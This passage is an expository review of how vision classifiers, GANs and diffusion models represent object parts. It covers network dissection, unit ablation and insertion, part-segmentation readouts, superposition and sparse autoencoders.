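Zhou and colleagues widened only AlexNet's last convolutional layer in one experiment. In another, they tripled the width of every convolutional layer except the first. This increased the number of distinct detectors throughout the network but changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

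### Features that change layer

Training can also change where in the network a feature appears. Fel and colleagues found that the average complexity of features in ResNet-50 rose quickly and then levelled off. But complexity fell as training continued for the 1% of features that contributed most to the class scores. These important features became readable closer to the network's input, which Fel and colleagues compare to sedimentation.

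However, they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the decrease could mean either that individual features moved to earlier layers or that different, simpler features became important.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed individual features during training. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer at many points during training and treated its latents as the features.

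To follow a latent, they recorded how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 test images and looked for latents at other layers and epochs that ranked the images similarly. They also applied the original autoencoder at those layers and epochs, and used whichever comparison gave the closer match. They calculated the latent's position at each epoch as a weighted average of the layers with strong matches. They counted a latent as migrating if its matches were concentrated in a few layers and its position moved by more than one layer between the beginning and end of its active period.

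Migration towards the input means that an earlier layer starts to compute something that was previously clearest in a later layer.

Most migration happened early in training and was towards the input. At most 4% of the latents from any one layer and epoch moved towards deeper layers. Where migration was strongest, latents moved an average of about 2.5 layers towards the input. Those found after the first epoch typically started around layers 3 to 5 and ended around layers 1 to 3.

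Deeper layers stabilised first. A latent counted as stable if it moved by less than half a layer overall and stayed close to one layer for at least 70% of its weighted active time. Early layers also became more stable during training, but never as much as the deep ones. This pattern may seem surprising because deep layers depend on the output of early ones.

The method may explain some of this difference. Järve and colleagues analysed only the CLS token, a set of values the transformer uses to summarise the whole image. It starts out identical for every image and gathers information about the image from layer to layer, so it contains less in early layers, which may make features there harder to follow.

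The features also became more specific. Among those that Järve and colleagues classified, 70 of 825 (8%) responded mainly to one ImageNet class after the first epoch, compared with 461 of 1,406 (33%) after the last. A feature's type was not clearly related to its migration.

None of these results is specific to parts. Järve and colleagues sorted features by the ImageNet classes that activated them and did not use part labels. A wheel feature would respond to many kinds of vehicle, so it could be put in the same "other" group as a colour or a background. Because the CLS token describes the whole image, the analysis can't test whether a feature responds at the position of a wheel. The results also come from small networks trained with class labels, and Järve and colleagues say that stronger claims would require repeated training runs.

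## What do image generators learn about parts?

An image generator has to draw a car's wheels in some position, while a classifier can often recognize the car without locating them, so training puts more pressure on the generator to handle parts separately. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues asked whether generators have units that correspond to things such as doors and trees, or produce them only as patterns of pixels.

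The generators studied were progressive GANs, which learn to generate small images first and larger ones later in training. Each trained on a single kind of scene, such as living rooms or bedrooms.

### Units that fire before the image exists

In a classifier, a wheel in the photograph causes a wheel unit to fire. A generator's units fire before the image exists, so they can't detect a window in it, although they may help to produce one. For example, the kitchen generator in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues uses 15 convolutional layers to turn 512 random numbers into an image 256 pixels wide. After a unit in layer 5 fires, ten more layers must run before there is a picture.

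A match between a unit's feature map and the windows in a generated picture is only a correlation. The unit might produce the windows, or it might produce the curtains that usually hang beside them. To find out which, researchers change the unit's activation and look at the new picture. This is more informative than ablating a unit in a classifier, which shows only how far a score or the accuracy falls.

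A generator's early feature maps are much coarser than its images. Layer 4's maps are 8 by 8, so each entry corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in the image. Layer 5's maps are 16 by 16, so each square is 16 pixels wide. A unit in these layers can influence roughly where a window goes, but the window's exact edges depend on later layers.

### Scoring a match

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues scored units by their IoU with a segmentation network's labels. Instead of having each unit fire on a fixed share of all pixels, as in their studies of classifiers, they chose a separate threshold *t* for every pair of unit and concept:

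*t* = the threshold that maximises *I*(*A*; *B*) ÷ *H*(*A*, *B*)

Here *A* indicates whether the unit's enlarged feature map exceeds the threshold at a pixel, and *B* indicates whether the pixel belongs to the concept. The joint entropy *H* measures the total uncertainty about *A* and *B*. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if *A* and *B* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

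Suppose windows cover 10% of the pixels and a unit is active only on windows. At a threshold where the unit fires on every window pixel, the ratio and the IoU are both 1. At a stricter threshold where it fires on half of them, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the IoU to 0.5, so the formula selects the first threshold.

The flexible threshold therefore removes the limit that a fixed firing area puts on the scores of large parts and objects. It also means that scores from *GAN Dissection* can't be compared with those from the studies of classifiers. For example, a unit in a dining-room generator had an IoU of 0.34 with tables, and a unit in a living-room generator had an IoU of 0.29 with sofas. These high scores may be partly due to each unit having the best threshold for its concept. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of images, which reduces the risk of fitting them to chance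 patterns.

Unrealistic pictures can also make the labels wrong. In bedrooms generated by an older type of GAN, distorted images caused errors in the segmentation network's output, and some units received labels such as "sky" and "ground". Bau and colleagues reduced the number of irrelevant labels by excluding the units most active in unrealistic images.

### Scoring a cause

To test whether units help to produce a concept, Bau and colleagues compared two altered versions of each picture. In one, they ablated a set of units. In the other, they inserted the same units by setting each one to its average activation where the concept is present. The average causal effect of a set of units *U* on a concept *c* is

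δ = E[*s*(inserted image)] − E[*s*(ablated image)]

where *s* is 1 where the segmentation network finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many images and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the result by how common the concept is in unaltered images, so that they can compare rare concepts with common ones.

Suppose doors normally cover 2% of the tested positions. If inserting the units raises this to 7% and ablating them lowers it to 1%, the effect is (0.07 − 0.01) ÷ 0.02 = 3. Most of this comes from insertion. A high score can therefore mean that the units are enough to produce a door without meaning that they are necessary for every door. The ablation result alone is better evidence that they are necessary.

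Objects usually depend on more than one unit. In layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. Bau and colleagues wanted to find the 20 units with the greatest joint effect, but there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. So they gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 that set how strongly to alter it. They adjusted all the weights together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty for large weights, and kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

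### Parts appear in the middle layers

In the living-room generator, only two units in the first layer matched a concept, and both tended to fire on the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

A classifier has roughly the reverse order, with edges and colours first and objects last, which makes sense because a classifier starts with pixels and a generator ends with them. The generator's first layer is one step from the random numbers, and its last layers fill in fine detail. Objects and parts are in the middle layers, where the feature maps are large enough to give them a position but too coarse to specify their surfaces.

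The middle layers are also the most useful in StyleGAN2, a later design that produces more realistic images. *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation*, by Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn (2021), tested how well a small network could outline the parts of a face from the generator's activations. The network's IoU, weighted toward larger regions, was 79.1 out of 100 with the layers whose maps are 16 or 32 entries wide, 59.6 with coarser layers and 69.0 with finer ones.

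Better generators seem to have more units that match concepts. Giving the second network in a progressive GAN statistics about whole batches of images made the pictures more realistic and varied. Bau and colleagues found that this change also raised the number of different objects, parts and materials with matching units by more than 40%. In a bedroom generator, more units came to match objects as training went on. Classifiers show no consistent link between performance and the number of detectors, but the evidence for generators comes from only a few versions of one design.

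### Do parts outnumber objects?

Some units in generators match parts that people would recognise. A conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies, and a kitchen generator has units for the legs of tall stools.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues counted the matches in every layer of a generator of kitchen images, using the same concepts and thresholds as for their VGG-16 scene classifier. Layer 5 had the most matches, with 41 for parts, 19 for objects, 6 for colours and 1 for a material. They conclude that this generator, unlike the classifier, matches more parts than whole objects. It is unclear from their wording whether the 41 are units or distinct concepts.

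The figure of 41 probably greatly overstates the number of semantic parts, because only 112 of the 1,452 part classes are semantic parts, such as a stool's leg, and the rest are halves of objects. If matches were spread evenly over the classes, about 38 of the 41 would be halves and 3 would be semantic parts. The true split may be less extreme, but Bau and colleagues give no separate total for halves. Semantic parts outnumber objects only if at most 21 of the 41 are halves.

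Counting halves as parts also lowers the object count, because a unit labelled "top half of oven" might otherwise count as an oven unit. In the even-spread example, moving the 38 halves to the object count would give 57 objects and 3 parts.

Even so, the halves can't fully explain the difference between the two networks, because the classifier's 22 parts and 51 objects came from the same list. Generator units may tend to cover smaller pieces of an object. The difference may also come from the pictures, since the classifier's test images covered 365 kinds of scene, while kitchens have a limited range of objects, each of which still adds four halves to the list. Testing a scene classifier only on kitchens would give a fairer comparison.

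### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues also compared the automatic labels with human descriptions for all 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. Between five and nine people described each unit in one or two words, based on the images that activated it most. For 201 units (39%), at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker".

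Of these 201 units, 154 also received an automatic label with an IoU above 0.05. For 104 of them, the automatic label was the same word that people had used. Most of the other 50 labels differed slightly in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". When Bau and colleagues asked people to rate the 154 automatic labels, most raters accepted 149 of them (97%).

When people and the segmentation network disagreed about what a unit detected, either could be wrong. People called one unit a sofa unit after seeing the 20 images that activated it most strongly, but across 1,000 images it fired more on ceilings. Another unit fired on the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures. People recognised these at once, but the segmentation network had no label for them.

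The 104 exact matches are about 20% of the layer's units. Some of the other 80% may still respond to something recognisable, since the test requires both a shared human word and a suitable label. The study doesn't separate parts from objects, so it can't show whether people agree as often about units for table legs as about units for tables.

### Taking windows away

In a generator of conference-room images, ablating 20 units removed most of the window pixels. Ablating the same number of units also removed most people and curtains. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

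The result for windows depended on the kind of room. In bedrooms, windows were about as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a concept is easy to remove if the training photographs sometimes lack it. Chairs are practically essential in a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

A simpler possible explanation is that the bedroom generator spreads windows over more units, so more of each window survives when Bau and colleagues ablate their usual 20. They could test this by ablating larger and larger sets of units in that generator. If ablating 60 units removed the windows cleanly, the number of units that produce windows would explain the difference, rather than whether a bedroom needs them.

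Counting pixels can also overstate the effect of ablation. In some scenes, a painting replaced a window, so the segmentation network would record the window as missing even though the wall still had a framed rectangle on it.

A single unit seldom fully explains why an object appears in a generated image, as the kitchen generator shows. Bau and colleagues tested whether unit 314, which matches parts of windows, could predict which pictures would contain a window covering more than 5% of the image. A threshold on the unit's strongest activation predicted this correctly 78.2% of the time. But many pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can also produce windows.

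The result was similar for trees in the church generator. Ablating the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. That is a large effect for only 4% of the layer's units, but almost half of the tree area remained.

When the generator's tree units were turned off, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes details that the finished picture hides. Alternatively, later layers might create the wall only once the tree units are off, using the building on either side as a guide. Comparing the activity of window units at a tree's location before and after the tree units are turned off would help decide between these explanations.

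### Putting doors in

In the opposite test, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to a high value at one position in layer 4 of the church generator. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures and measured how many new door pixels appeared.

Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost impossible to add to trees or the sky. The same activation values produced doors of different sizes and styles to match different buildings. The units therefore make a door more likely at a position rather than storing a fixed picture of one, and the rest of the network determines what the door looks like.

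Insertion could also enlarge an existing door, so not all of the new pixels belonged to new doors. This inflates the measured effect on buildings, where most doors are.

To find out why some insertions fail, Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers. The change grew until layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. In a short account of the same work, *On the Units of GANs* (2019), they write that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't suit its surroundings.

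"Veto" may suggest more than the experiment shows. In training, the later layers seldom if ever received door activations surrounded by sky activations, so they may not have learned any response to the combination. Bau and colleagues call it an open question how the generator suppresses the door. The experiment does show that a unit can help cause a door in one place and have almost no effect in another, a difference that an average over all positions would hide.

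### Parts without a list of concepts

All these tests depend on a segmentation network, which can find only the concepts on its list. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) looked for parts in StyleGAN without such a network. They used k-means clustering to sort the positions in a layer into a chosen number of groups, so that positions in the same group had similar activation values across all the units.

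In a layer with maps 32 entries wide, the groups corresponded well to recognisable regions, including the eyes, nose and mouth in faces and the bed, pillows and windows in bedrooms. The calculation used no labels, but Collins and colleagues chose the layer and the number of groups by looking at the results. More groups might have split an eye into pupil and eyelid, and fewer might have merged the nose with the cheeks. The groups show that some parts differ from their surroundings in the generator's activations, but not that the generator has one correct way to divide a face.

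They then used the clusters to edit single parts. StyleGAN controls an image by multiplying each unit's whole feature map by a number, which depends on the random input. To copy the eyes of one face to another, Collins and colleagues replaced these multipliers only for the units that were most active in the eye cluster:

new multiplier = old multiplier + *q* × (reference multiplier − old multiplier)

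Here *q* is 1 for units chosen for the edit and 0 for most others. A unit's multiplier is the same at every position in the image, so if the unit affected the eyes and the hair equally, changing its multiplier would change both. A change confined to the eyes is therefore evidence that the chosen units mainly affect the eyes.

Across 50,000 generated faces, changes to the eyes and mouth stayed mostly within those parts, while changes to the nose also slightly altered the rest of the face. Noses may be harder to separate because their shape is related to the shape and angle of the whole face, so a generator that changed them independently would produce less realistic pictures.

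*Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing* (2021) describes editing a single region of an image as still difficult, despite much progress in editing whole images. It presents a method that searches for changes to the generator's input that affect one chosen region.

### Part outlines from a few labelled images

Two research groups then used generators to produce part labels. Zhang, Ling and colleagues (2021) built *DatasetGAN*, which enlarges all of StyleGAN's feature maps to the size of the image, giving 5,056 activation values for each pixel. A person outlined the parts in a few generated images, and small networks called readouts learned to predict each pixel's part from its activation values. Training the readouts leaves the generator unchanged.

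For faces, 16 images, each labelled in detail, were enough to learn 34 parts. Outlining every part of one face took more than 19 minutes, and a face image 1,024 pixels wide has over a million labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so these labels are worth much less than a million independent examples, but they still provide more human guidance than "16 examples" suggests.

Zhang and colleagues used the readout to label 10,000 generated images, trained an ordinary segmentation network on them, and tested that network on real photographs. Its mean IoU was 53.5 for the 34 face parts and 62.3 for 20 car parts. A similar network trained directly on the 16 labelled images scored 45.8 and 33.9. The higher scores are good evidence that the generator supplies useful information, but they also depend on the segmentation network, which was pretrained on ImageNet.

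Most errors involved thin parts, such as wrinkles and birds' legs, or parts without a visible edge, such as a cat's neck. The generator drew birds' legs so poorly that the annotator could barely outline them, and a readout can't recover a part that the generator hardly draws. The generator draws a cat's fur without difficulty, but nothing in the picture marks where the neck ends.

With one labelled face, Tritrong and colleagues' largest readout scored 77.9 on ten classes, including eyes, hair and background. An ordinary segmentation network needed about 150 labelled faces to do as well. The results varied widely between classes. Even with ten labelled images, the score was 82.9 for noses but only 27.0 for ears. Horses were harder than faces and needed more than one labelled image, partly because their poses vary and the line between leg and body is unclear.

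### What comes from the generator and what comes from the readout?

A good score could mean that the generator already separates the parts or that the readout has learned to separate them. To distinguish these explanations, Tritrong and colleagues tried simpler readouts. The simplest was linear. It took a weighted sum of the activations at each pixel separately, so it couldn't use the shape of the surrounding region. It still scored 74.0, less than four points below the largest readout. Most of the necessary information must therefore be in the generator's activations in a form that a linear readout can use.

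They also trained readouts on activations from networks that had learned other tasks:

| Task the network had learned | One labelled face | Ten labelled faces |
|---|---|---|
| Generating faces (StyleGAN2) | 77.9 | 85.2 |
| Compressing and reconstructing faces | 51.6 | 65.5 |
| Restoring colour | 49.1 | 66.1 |
| Finding edges | 48.9 | 70.3 |
| Reassembling scrambled pieces | 41.6 | 60.4 |
| Smoothing an image while keeping its edges | 29.2 | 54.5 |

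The differences show that the readout can't produce good outlines from any activations whatsoever. They don't isolate the effect of the task, because the networks also differ in design and training photographs. A StyleGAN2 with random weights would have shown how much the design contributes without training.

Tritrong and colleagues drew arbitrary regions on a face, unrelated to its features or visible edges, and trained a readout to find them from the generator's activations. The readout marked the same regions on other faces, even when a change of pose stretched them. A readout's success with noses therefore doesn't show that the generator represents the nose as a unit. The generator provides correspondence, meaning that the same place on two different faces has similar activations, and a readout can use this to find a region whether or not it is a natural part.

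This experiment also limits what *DatasetGAN* can show. An annotator chose its 34 face parts, and a different annotator could have chosen 20 or 50. The clusters that Collins and colleagues found are better evidence that some boundaries come from the generator, because no one drew those boundaries in advance. Tritrong and colleagues show their results for arbitrary regions only as pictures. The comparison would be stronger if they had measured whether arbitrary regions need more labels than eyes and noses.

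### Diffusion models

Most text-to-image systems now use diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. The same network runs at every step, so researchers have to ask in which layer and at which step a part appears.

Text-to-image models also have a richer training signal than the GANs above, because they learn from images with captions. A caption can mention a wheel or a dog's ears, although it doesn't mark where they are. These models are therefore not as free of part labels as a generator trained on unlabelled images of kitchens.

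In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* still described network dissection of diffusion models as unexplored. Researchers had mostly used sparse autoencoders instead. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained them on four blocks of layers in SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one step. Each autoencoder had 5,120 latents, of which at most 160 were active at any position.

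They tested the latents much as Bau and colleagues had tested units, by switching them on and off. In one example, they generated a pig and a bunny from the same random noise, then moved the most distinctive latents from the pig to the bunny. The result had features of both animals. Across nine kinds of edit, latents gave a better balance than single units between making the intended change and preserving the rest of the picture. The exception was deleting objects, which sometimes moved the object elsewhere instead. Changing whole activations directly, without an autoencoder, was also highly effective.

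The edits included adding objects and changing their pose, colour or material, but none targeted a part. Surkov and colleagues found that one block contributed most to edits of objects and local details, and another contributed most to edits of colour, material and style. This resembles the order in progressive GANs, where objects come before surfaces, but it doesn't show how many latents match parts.

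*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* provides more direct evidence about parts. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled latents with a method close to network dissection. They generated 40,000 images, outlined the objects automatically, and gave a latent an object's label if its active region overlapped the outline with an IoU above 0.5.

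The researchers then used the labelled latents to predict where each noun in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, the predictions had a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the model's estimate of the image still showed nothing recognisable. Some of this overlap could come from common composition patterns, such as placing the main object near the centre. By the middle step, the layout was mostly fixed.

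In one picture, parts seem to become distinct later than whole objects. At the middle step, the region predicted for "church" covered the building, including its doors and windows. At the last step, the region excluded the doors and windows, and Tinaz and colleagues suggest that more specific latents had taken over those areas. If this is typical, the model first determines where the church goes and later divides it into parts.

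One church is weak evidence for that order. Each step also had its own autoencoder, so the difference could partly reflect differences in how the autoencoders divided up the activations. The interventions don't resolve this because they involved whole objects. Tinaz and colleagues could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture in the early steps, but not in the middle or late ones. Trying the same with a church's door would show whether a part's position stays adjustable for longer than its object's.

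*SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for all the blocks and steps it examines, which avoids the problem of separate autoencoders. Even so, the latents that best represent a concept change from block to block, and traces of a concept can remain after an attempt to erase it. Counting part latents in one block could therefore miss parts that other latents represent in other blocks, just as testing one window unit misses windows that other units produce.

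Diffusion models may also represent simple features in different layers than GANs do. In *DifFRACT* (2026), image latents from an early layer of a diffusion model respond to colours and to simple geometry such as vertical edges. A progressive GAN has similar units near its output. The difference is probably because a diffusion model receives a noisy image at every step, so its early layers process pixels the way a classifier's early layers do.

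Some recent studies add human labels at a later stage. *CASL* (2026) first trains an autoencoder on the model's activations without labels, then uses labelled examples to learn a linear mapping from the autoencoder's latents to concepts chosen by people, and finally changes the activations to test the mapping. As with the readouts for StyleGAN, a successful mapping shows that the information is available, but not that the model has a separate latent for each concept.

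*PartStickers* (2025) uses part labels to train the generator itself. It cuts labelled parts out of photographs, places them on a grey background, and trains additional weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts such as "a leg of a dog". The trained model can draw a leg without the dog, but it has learned from outlines people drew to show where legs end.

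## Are parts held by single units or by combinations?

Most of the counts so far assume that each part detector is a single unit. But a layer could also represent a wheel as a pattern of activity across many units, none of which responds only to wheels. A search for wheel units would then miss most of what the layer encodes about wheels. The evidence points to something in between, since single units match human concepts far better than random mixtures of units do, but small groups usually match them better still.

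### Rotating the axes

At each position in an image, a layer with 256 units produces 256 activation values, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Bau and colleagues quote an earlier finding that high-level units are no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. If so, a unit that matches wheels is not special, because almost any direction in the space would match some concept.

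To test this, Bau and colleagues took layer 5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes and rotated its axes at random. In a layer with two units, *a* and *b*, a 45-degree rotation would replace them with the axes (*a* + *b*) ÷ √2 and (*b* − *a*) ÷ √2. With 256 units, each new axis is a weighted sum of all the old ones. Bau and colleagues then applied network dissection to the new axes as if they were units.

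The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original values exactly. If *f*(*x*) is the layer's output, *Q* the rotation and *g* the rest of the network, then

*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q* *f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives the same answers as before. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use the rotated values directly. They froze an AlexNet up to layer 5 and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

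The match with human concepts changed much more. After the rotation, the layer's axes matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The larger the rotation, the fewer concepts the axes matched. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network lost more, probably because it had more to begin with.

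This is strong evidence against the idea that any direction is as good as any other. It also shows that a network doesn't need units that people recognise to do its task well.

The experiment compares units with random directions, not with the best possible directions. A random rotation mixes each unit with 255 others, so it would ruin the match with wheels whether one unit detects them or eight units each respond to them from a different angle. The result therefore shows that the original axes are special, but not that each axis represents a whole concept.

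Some of the drop may occur because the layer replaces each unit's negative totals with zero, so a single unit can output zero at most positions. A weighted sum of 256 units is rarely zero, and its highest values can come from many different units. The 80% figure also covers every kind of concept, not just parts.

### Several units for one part

For parts specifically, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that searching for combinations of units raised mean AP in layer 5 of their AlexNet from 19.0 to 24.2.

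Some parts gained much more than the average. For an aeroplane's body, a combination of 49 units raised AP from 29.3 to 46.3, and for a cow's head, 34 units raised it from 24.6 to 41.7. Of the 27 parts for which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues give individual scores, 7 pass the cut-off of 30 with a single unit and 10 with a combination. So most of the parts that the layer detects by this standard need only one unit.

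Adding more units doesn't always help. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pooled the boxes from all 256 units, mean AP fell to 9.2, because irrelevant units added false alarms. The search did better by finding units that complement each other, and 57% of the units selected were not among the best individual units for the part.

Pooling boxes is a crude way to combine units, since one unit can add detections but can't remove another unit's false detections. A layer could therefore contain more information about a part than these combinations capture.

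### One unit for several parts

A unit can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. One example is the unit in the same AlexNet that fires on cars' wheels, cows' legs and cats' paws. A unit that fires on the wheels of both cars and bicycles is not polysemantic, because it is a general wheel detector.

This unit may respond to only one thing after all. Wheels, legs and paws are all at the bottom of an object, where it touches the ground. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the unit may respond to a more complex pattern that people don't notice. One could test the role of position with photographs of a spare wheel mounted on the back of a car. If the unit didn't respond to the spare wheel, its response would depend more on position than on the wheel itself.

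The annotators judged each object class separately, so they could also have missed that the unit responds strongly to wheels and only weakly to paws. In that case, "wheel" would still be a reasonable label.

### Clusters of activity

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for parts in the joint activity of all the units in a layer. They showed photographs of six kinds of vehicle to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They rescaled the layer's activation values at each position to the same overall strength, so that only the units' relative activity mattered. For each kind of vehicle, they then grouped the values from many positions with k-means clustering, as Collins and colleagues later did for StyleGAN. In the layer they used for their main results, this gave 176 to 257 clusters per kind of vehicle.

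A cluster can serve as a part detector. The closer the activation values at a position are to the cluster's centre, the more confident the detection. Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it was close enough to the labelled part, for example within 56 pixels. They then compared the best cluster for each part with the best single unit. The table gives the mean AP for five of the vehicles:

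| Vehicle | Best single unit | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 36 | 53 |
| Aeroplane | 28 | 37 |
| Bicycle | 75 | 83 |
| Motorbike | 53 | 67 |
| Bus | 43 | 53 |

The comparison favours the clusters in two ways. Each set of clusters had to describe only one kind of vehicle, while the units had to help distinguish all 1000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues also wrote the list of parts themselves and defined each part as a single visual pattern, so the list includes items such as "front bumper and ground".

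The difference was smaller on an existing dataset with labelled points on each vehicle. For cars, the mean AP was 38 for the best single units and 45 for clusters. With only 64 clusters, it was still 40. A linear classifier trained on the labels reached 58 using the same kind of activation values, so the layer contained more information about these points than either the units or the clusters captured.

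Clusters don't correspond neatly to parts either. Most matched one to three parts, usually because the parts looked alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. Others responded to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. Wang and colleagues judged by eye that about 70% of the clusters picked out patches that looked alike, compared with about 30% of the units.

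### Learned weights

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used labels to find the best combination of units for each concept. Like network dissection, their method treats a unit as firing where its activation is in its top 0.5%. It then learns a weight *w* for each unit and computes a score at every position:

*s* = Σ *w*ₖ × *F*ₖ

Here *F*ₖ is 1 where unit *k* fires and 0 elsewhere. The method marks a position as part of the concept if *s* is above zero.

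Negative weights make it possible to use a polysemantic unit to detect a part, even when no single unit detects that part properly by itself. Suppose one unit fires on wheels and legs and has a weight of +1 for "wheel", while another fires only on legs and has a weight of −2. The score is 1 on a wheel, so the method marks the position, but 1 − 2 = −1 on a leg, so it doesn't.

Fong and Vedaldi mainly tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 concepts in Broden that have outlines. Unlike Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, they chose the best single unit and learned the weights for combining units on one set of images, then scored both on another. On average, learned combinations did better than single units at outlining a concept and at telling whether an image contained it. For some colours, combinations did up to four times as well.

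They also limited how many of layer 5's 256 units a combination could use. The average score for outlining parts peaked at 8 units and then fell. For objects it peaked at 16 units, and for colours at 128. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later used three of these options as baselines: a single unit, 16 units and all the units in a layer.

The rotation experiment is compatible with about eight units per part. If a combination gives equal weight to 8 units, its direction has a coordinate of 1 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.35 along each of their axes. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space typically has a coordinate of about 1 ÷ √256 ≈ 0.06 along each axis. The direction for a part could therefore be much closer to a few of the original axes than a random direction is, without coinciding with any of them.

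The scoring method probably exaggerates the advantage of combinations. Each unit fires on a fixed 0.5% of positions, which limits a single unit's IoU for a large part, but eight units together can cover up to 4%. A fairer comparison would also let the single unit fire on 4% of positions.

The outlining score also uses only images that contain the concept. If a unit fires on both wheels and legs, its response to legs lowers its wheel score only in photographs that contain both. A single unit or a combination can therefore score high even if it often fires on other things in photographs without the concept.

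### Counting the false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that units look selective mainly because researchers use scores that overlook errors. They recorded an AlexNet's activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. They studied 233 units from layer 5 and almost 5,000 from the two layers after it. They also examined a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had labelled as object detectors.

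One of the scores they criticise compares a unit's average activation for a class, *m*, with its average for all other classes, *n*:

(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

Suppose, for example, that a unit fires with a strength of 10 on 10% of the photographs in one class and on 0.1% of all the others. Then *m* is 1, *n* is 0.01 and the score is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But the unit misses 90% of its class. In a collection of this size, it would fire on about 72 photographs from the class and 721 from other classes, so about 91% of its responses would be to the wrong class.

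Gale and colleagues therefore recommend a score called informedness, which counts both kinds of error. It is the share of images in the class on which the unit fires, minus the share of all other images on which it fires. They found that even the most selective units missed many images of their class, fired on many images of other classes, or both. They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks don't contain object detectors.

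This conclusion doesn't directly apply to parts, because Gale and colleagues compared units only with whole classes. A perfect wheel detector would fire on sports cars, buses and bicycles, and its responses to all but one of these classes would count as false alarms. Even a perfect dog detector would score badly, because each breed is a separate class. The AP test is fairer because it uses part labels to identify false alarms, but most parts fail that test too.

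Gale and colleagues contrast these units with those in some recurrent networks, which process items in sequence. Some units in those networks responded to only one letter or word. These selective units appeared only when the network had to remember several words at once, and one explanation is that separate units stop the words from blending together. Such units may be less useful in an image classifier, because a wheel and a window usually occupy different positions on its feature maps.

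### More concepts than units

A layer can use fewer units by sharing them between things that seldom appear at the same position, as GoogLeNet seems to do for cars and dogs. Layer 5 of AlexNet has 256 units, while the Broden dataset alone lists 1,197 concepts. Fong and Vedaldi argue from this kind of mismatch that networks must represent at least some concepts with combinations of units.

The most common theory of how networks represent parts with combinations of units is superposition, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* as a way for a network to represent more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activation values, and the directions are not all at right angles to each other.

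For example, two units can represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the units' activations extend in that feature's direction. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 for A and cos 120° = −0.5 for B and C. Replacing negative values with zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present with a strength of 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its actual strength. The arrangement works well as long as the features seldom occur together.

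Each unit then contributes to several features, which would make it look polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic units without using superposition. If its features were rotated relative to its units, the units would respond to mixtures of concepts even if the layer had fewer features than units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If parts correspond to directions rather than units, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this without labels. It takes a list of activation values *x* from a network and computes the activations *z* of a much larger number of latents, most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

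*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

The encoder *E* and the decoder *D* are grids of weights, *b* is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has its own direction in *D*. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by how active it is, plus the offsets. In the basic design, training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

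Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zᵢ*|

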